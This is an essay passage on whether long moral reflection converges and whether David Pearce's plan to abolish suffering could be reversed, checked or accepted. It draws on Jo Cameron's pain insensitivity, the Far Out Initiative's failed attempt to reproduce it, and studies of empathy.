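Hanson has objected that a long reflection would need a world government strong enough to stop anyone from acting early, and that such a government might never give up its power. It would also need a policy on self-modification. If some groups altered their own values during the reflection, they would change the judgement everyone was waiting for, but a ban would keep present values in place for centuries.

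Even a well-run reflection might not produce agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that current moral agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. People with very different views all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, those who care only about pleasure and those who care about satisfying preferences will want increasingly different things. People also conform to avoid trouble. After years of pressure from the American government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation.

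Past moral progress does not show that reflection leads to the truth. As Forethought points out, modern people would find that history had moved towards their own values, whatever those values were. Some of the progress also came from people campaigning on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do and future beings designed to enjoy servitude would not want to do.

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If two people take equal steps in independent random directions, they will typically be about √(2*n*) steps apart after *n* steps, which is 14 after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand. If each step also took them a tenth of the way back towards some common point, the gap would settle at about three steps.

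Reflection therefore converges only if something brings people's views back together. A moral realist may expect the truth to do this, at least for people who want to find it and act on it. A shared human nature might also do it, but people who rewrote their own minds would no longer share one. Forethought expects some people to stay human while others alter themselves in many different ways. Better advice from machines would correct factual errors, but it would not make people start from the same values or reflect in the same way.

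MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would in expectation achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value, and he now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent. In the essay, he and his co-author place most of their hope in trade and compromise between groups that only partly agree. If they are right, a species may not need a single set of values to have a good future, but it will need to prevent any one group from imposing its values on the rest before they can bargain.

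## Would abolishing suffering pass these tests?

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to end suffering altogether. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove unpleasant experience from all sentient life over the next thousand years or so, and that the world's last unpleasant experience will have a precise date. His proposal is a useful test case because groups that agree on little else could probably agree that people should suffer less.

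### Pain as information

Pearce would replace pain and misery with "gradients of bliss". People would always feel good, but better at some times than at others, and the differences would guide them as pain and pleasure do now. Someone who touched a hot stove would still feel good, but less so, and would pull her hand away to feel better.

Pearce contrasts this with the laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own pleasure centres and prefers the lever to food, sleep and sex. He thinks a person could legitimately choose such a life, but he expects most people to choose a busier one, because raising dopamine usually makes people keener to act. He cites tuberculosis patients who took the drug iproniazid in the 1950s as early evidence that lasting good spirits are possible. Many became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed, and the effect did not fade with continued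 use.

In theory, abolishing suffering could leave people's choices unchanged. Suppose a woman's feelings range from −10 in agony to 10 in joy, and she chooses whatever she expects will make her feel best. A treatment turns every feeling *x* into 8 + 0.2*x*, so agony becomes 6, an ordinary day becomes 8 and joy stays at 10. Everything now feels good, but she will choose as before, because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

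That works only if the treatment compresses all feelings equally. Suppose it dulls only pain. A dancer twists her ankle, and continuing would bring her 5 units of pain and 2 of pleasure, so she stops. If the treatment cuts the pain to a tenth, continuing brings 0.5 units of pain and still 2 of pleasure, so she keeps dancing and damages the joint.

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a related reason why evolution produced agony instead of a painless warning. He suggested that a "little red flag" in the brain would work only if animals never overruled it (quoted in Renstrom, 2018, *It's the End of the World as We Know It*). Similarly, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, said that if his agonising shoulder injury gave only a painless warning, he would probably forget and move the shoulder. Another reader wanted a knob that halved every pain, so that the warnings would remain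 but would seldom cause more than brief suffering.

Whether the treatment would change values depends partly on what values are. Pearce defines value as a kind of experience, so for him there is nothing further to lose once every experience is good. Most parents, however, want their children to be safe, not just to feel content about them. A higher baseline mood need not alter that wish, though it might affect which wishes people form. One reader's happiness had fallen sharply, partly because of a bereavement. The reader still held many of the attitudes formed in happier days, but found them very hard to keep up and doubted they would ever have formed without the happiness. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a treatment that changed only an adult's experience could change the values of a child who grew up with it.

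### Jo Cameron

Pearce's best evidence is the case of Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes an operation she had at 66 on the base of her thumb, which usually hurts a great deal afterwards. She had a normal anaesthetic, but then rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took no painkiller except paracetamol. After a hip replacement at 65, her scores had all been 0 apart from a single 1. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

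Habib and colleagues found that she has a common, less active variant of FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body produces. About 26 per cent of all copies of the gene are this variant. She also has a much rarer deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters near FAAH. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain.

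The missing stretch belongs to a neighbouring gene called FAAH-OUT. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch out of human cells in the laboratory, and FAAH activity fell by about half. They traced the fall to the loss of a switch in the stretch that normally boosts FAAH, and to chemical tags that build up at the start of FAAH and suppress it when FAAH-OUT is less active.

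Pearce (2026) calls Cameron the proof of concept and says that she is not impaired by any functional or behavioural measure. However, the case report describes several problems. She often cuts and burns herself, and may not notice a burn until she smells her flesh burning. By the time doctors examined her hip and thumb, arthritis had badly damaged both without hurting her. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences. She is still fit and cheerful at an age when many people are neither, but it would be wrong to say that she has lost nothing.

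It is also uncertain whether the two mutations explain Cameron's condition. A Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large British health database, and reportedly found several people with both mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. If that informal search is right, something else in her genes or life must matter too.

### People who feel no pain at all

People born without a working copy of another gene, SCN9A, do much worse. The gene makes a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for an infection, and no one X-rayed it for weeks. *Case Report* describes a Chinese man who had repeated painless fractures from the age of ten and whose joints were deformed and unstable by his thirties. His older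 brother, who had similar symptoms, died in an accident.

Painlessness has occasional advantages. A woman described in _Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function_ gave birth without pain. But she also had appendicitis without pain, which is far more dangerous, and she lacked the sense of smell that sometimes warns Cameron of a burn. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, 2024) reports that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. Teaching also helps; by the age of five, the British girl had learned not to bite her fingers.

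These cases are a strong argument against simply switching pain off, but Pearce proposes to replace it with another signal, and none of these patients had one. The cases still show how well the substitute would have to work. It would have to be urgent enough to make a child stop a game, every time, for years before she was old enough to understand why. In *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, James Cox, a geneticist who worked on both studies of Cameron, asks where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a warning system that people need to live.

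### The attempt to copy Cameron

Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, in conversation with Pearce. The company set out to reproduce Cameron's condition in adult humans and farm animals. It planned to use drugs and gene editing, and to deliver the genetic treatment through a partner clinic in a charter city. Many people learned of the company from Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* in 2024.

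The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (2026) declares that programme dead. One reason is that a Pfizer compound that blocks the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide about tenfold in a trial but gave no useful relief from arthritis pain. Cameron's blood level was only 70 per cent above normal, so high anandamide cannot fully explain her painlessness. Mikaeili and colleagues add that companies have developed many such drugs over twenty years without getting one into clinical use, and that one caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH.

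The company's other main reason is that Cameron's genes shaped her brain from the start of its development. A treatment begun in adulthood would introduce her kind of chemistry to a brain that had developed without it. The Far Out Initiative now calls the attempt a "category error" and thinks it would have produced sedation rather than flourishing. This is unusually frank for an organisation that is raising money, and it is consistent with the failure of the drugs.

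Its new plan is to use focused ultrasound on four brain circuits that it associates with chronic suffering, while leaving responses to real threats intact. This is much more modest than Pearce's aim of replacing the capacity to suffer with something pleasant. In May 2026 it was seeking $100,000 on the funding platform Manifund to keep going for a year. Its page there lists an earlier donation of $50,000 and an account balance of $20. No treatment can currently give an adult a life like Cameron's.

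### Would painless people care about others?

If people feel for others partly by drawing on their own pain, abolishing pain could weaken their concern for anyone still suffering. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve people born insensitive to pain. They recognised pain in faces as well as other people did, and gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim showed no reaction, they tended to underestimate how much the injury would hurt. The patients with the most emotional empathy gave higher estimates, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. A later brain-imaging study by Danziger's team found that when such patients saw others in pain, two regions associated with sharing pain responded normally.

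This is fairly encouraging. Danziger's patients mostly made a factual mistake, and someone who underestimates how much a burn hurts may still want to help when she learns the truth. Empathetic patients seem to have found other ways to judge how much an injury hurts. But these patients could still feel grief, fear and loneliness, and may have understood a stranger's pain by comparing it with those feelings. Pearce's descendants would have no such feelings to compare it with.

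In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way published two double-blind experiments in which students took 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo. In the first, students read short stories about people who had suffered an injury or a loss, such as a deep cut or the death of a father. Those who had taken paracetamol thought the people were in less pain and felt less concern for them. In the second, students heard blasts of loud noise and judged how unpleasant the noise would be for someone else. Those who had taken paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant themselves and thought it would bother the other person less too.

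The concern scores matter more here than the estimates of pain, because a fall in concern comes closer to a change of values. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. They gave people an inert pill and told them it was a painkiller. It reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed these effects. But the follow-up study that found paracetamol also dulled people's pleasure in others' good fortune came from Mischkowski's own team rather than an independent one. Such findings can shrink a great deal when other laboratories repeat them, as the oxytocin findings did. The students also only reported their feelings in a laboratory, which doesn't show that they would ignore someone who had fallen in the street.

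Cameron's case is a little evidence on the other side. One reader of the profile pointed out that she has strong political opinions and dislikes Boris Johnson, so she is capable of disapproval. Designers might also be able to build in concern directly. Yudkowsky's Superhappies, for example, were ready to replace their shared pain with a plain urge to help. But adding that urge would be a second change to human nature, and much more obviously a change of values than the first.

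### Going back to suffering

Even if people could return to their old feelings, probably few would ask for the suffering back. Pearce himself writes that people in euphoric mania feel that everything is right and cannot believe that anything is wrong. He means this as praise, but it also describes someone who could not notice that a treatment had gone wrong.

People who refused to bring suffering back could be acting on values they held before the change. People today would also refuse to have cluster headaches restored after a cure, so the old and new values agree on that point. The danger is that the treatment might change something else as well. If it also made people care less about strangers, they would have to accept some misery to regain a concern they no longer missed.

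A population could reverse a change as long as it kept the old genes. The common FAAH variant now makes up 26 per cent of copies of the gene. If parents selected for it until it reached 90 per cent, about 19 people in 100 would still carry at least one copy of the ordinary version, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Later parents who wanted the ordinary version back could select for it. If the variant reached 100 per cent, the ordinary version would be gone, and parents would have to restore it by editing.

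Reversing the change would also require permission. Pearce now calls for "sequenced, monitored, reversible progress", which is sensible. But in 1995 he predicted that future societies might outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary states of mind, as cruel and immoral. A society with such a law could restore the old feelings but would punish anyone who did. It would also have locked in one view of suffering, however good its reasons.

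### What trials could catch

Before such a change spread, researchers could count injuries among volunteers, test their memory, and check whether they still went to a doctor in time. They could also study people who are naturally cheerful or insensitive to pain. Danziger's results suggest that tests of concern for others should use victims who hide their distress, because a treated person may respond normally to a scream and still overlook a neighbour who suffers quietly.

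However, researchers will find a side effect only if they think to look for it. People had taken paracetamol for about sixty years before Mischkowski and colleagues tested its effect on empathy. Cameron's mutations may have many effects to look for. When Mikaeili and colleagues compared her skin cells with those of four other women, 797 genes were at least twice as active in hers and 348 were less than half as active. Some differences would appear between any five people, and gene activity in skin differs from that in the brain, so nobody knows how many of these differences come from her mutations or what they do. Pearce also mentions gene-edited animals with raised moods that have shown no significant impairment since 2025, but he does not name a laboratory or a publication.

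Other effects would appear only when nearly everyone had changed. Renstrom finds it hard to imagine people keeping a sense of social responsibility in near-bliss. Pearce expects the opposite, arguing that misery makes people passive and self-absorbed. Both predictions are plausible, and a trial could test them on individuals, but not show whether a society would keep repairing its bridges and looking after its sick if nobody had ever been frightened or bereaved.

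### Grief that fits the loss

Even if people remained careful, kind and busy without suffering, some would object, as the engineer in Yudkowsky's story might, that certain kinds of suffering are correct responses to the world. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to console him, but they would have doubts about him if he cheered up too easily. Research suggests that many people recover from a spouse's death surprisingly quickly. In 2007, Dan Moller wrote that this was troubling as well as fortunate, because it may mean that they have stopped registering how much they lost.

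On this view, grief is partly a way of seeing that something terrible has happened. Someone who values her husband for his own sake will want to feel his death as bad, even if grieving does her no good. If the change made that impossible, its intended result would be objectionable by her current values.

Pearce can reply that his scheme lets feelings vary, so a widow could feel much worse than usual, think about her husband constantly and change her life because of his death. He insists that love and moral attention would survive and might become more intense. He also denies that suffering has any worth of its own. He argues that people who grow after a trauma do so despite it, and that they could still seek out difficulty and effort in a world without agony.

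The argument about growth misses the objection, because the widow does not claim that grief improves her. The argument about varying feelings is better, but if her mood fell from sublime to merely delightful, she would feel that life had become less good, not that something bad had happened. Pearce's last resort is his claim that value lies only in experience. If he is right, fitting the facts cannot make a painful feeling worth having. But someone who already cares about more than experience has no reason to accept that claim, and many people do care about more, judging by how many refuse Nozick's machine.

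But the objection covers only a small part of human suffering. Toothache, depression without a cause and the pain of the last weeks of some cancers are not fitting responses to anything. Even grief often lasts longer or goes deeper than the bereaved think right. Hardly anyone who defends grief would want to double it, so under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test they need to explain why the current amount is right. The case for keeping some grief is therefore compatible with abolishing most other suffering. It does count against the strong form of Pearce's programme, which would end every unpleasant feeling.

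### Adults, embryos and everyone

Three versions of the proposal give quite different answers to the three questions.

| Version | Can people undo it? | Can anyone check it first? | Is the intended result objectionable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary treatment for adults | Yes, if it lapses on its own | Only for people who have already suffered | Not to those who choose it knowingly |
| Selection of embryos | Not in the child, though later parents can choose differently | Slowly, as the children grow up | Hardly, while the effect is small |
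| Change to the whole population | Perhaps never | Not its effects on society | Yes, to those who value grief |

Voluntary treatment does best on reversibility, because a drug that wore off would return people to their earlier values whether or not they wanted to go back. People who prize their grief could decline treatment. This version is weakest on verification. Adults are the easiest people to test, and ordinary trials would show what the treatment did to them, as they did with the FAAH drugs. But a treated adult remembers pain and may draw on that memory when a friend is hurt, so researchers could learn little from her kindness about how someone who had never suffered would behave.

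Embryo selection does best on the intended result. Parents would choose among embryos they had already made, so each child would have a combination of genes that could have arisen anyway, and few people find a cheerful child abhorrent. Pearce regards this as a modest first step and thinks the case for it is already overwhelming. The effect would probably be modest too. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of more than 900 women having surgery for breast cancer, in which the 72 with two copies of the less active variant reported less pain from cold than the others. But mood depends on many genes with small effects. Suppose parents pick the highest-scoring of five embryos, and the scores have a correlation of 0.1 with happiness among siblings. The best of five scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the child would on average be about 0.12 standard deviations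 happier than the average sibling. She would be happier than a randomly chosen sibling about 53 per cent of the time.

This version is the hardest to undo, because the child never had another temperament and nobody can give her one. That matters little while the effect is so small. If better scores or repeated selection made it large, parents would be making a more serious decision for someone who could not be asked. Pearce replies that parents already impose a language, an economic system and often a religion on their children, and that the same objection would rule out correcting inherited diseases. This is a good reply when the aim is to spare a child severe pain, because she would almost certainly want that. It is weaker for removing the capacity to grieve, because adults disagree about whether they would want to lose it.

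Taking the whole population beyond the present human range would require editing, not just selection. Dozens of countries prohibit heritable editing, but the technique is improving. BioWorld (2026) reported in June that researchers at Columbia University had edited human embryos without the chromosome damage that earlier methods cause. This version, like the others, could aim at less than Pearce wants. If it removed only agony and left grief, regret and a working sense of danger, its intended result would be its best feature, since almost everyone's present values favour sparing children agony. Many people would have reason to refuse even a perfect version that removed all suffering.

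Abolishing suffering, in either form, does worst on the reversibility test. A population that had never suffered would know suffering only from records, and reading them might make bringing it back seem monstrous. If the change had also weakened people's concern for one another without anyone noticing, the evidence would be in the same records, in accounts of people who sat up all night with the sick because they could not bear to leave them. Readers who had never found anything hard to bear might see this as just another example of suffering and miss the concern behind it.
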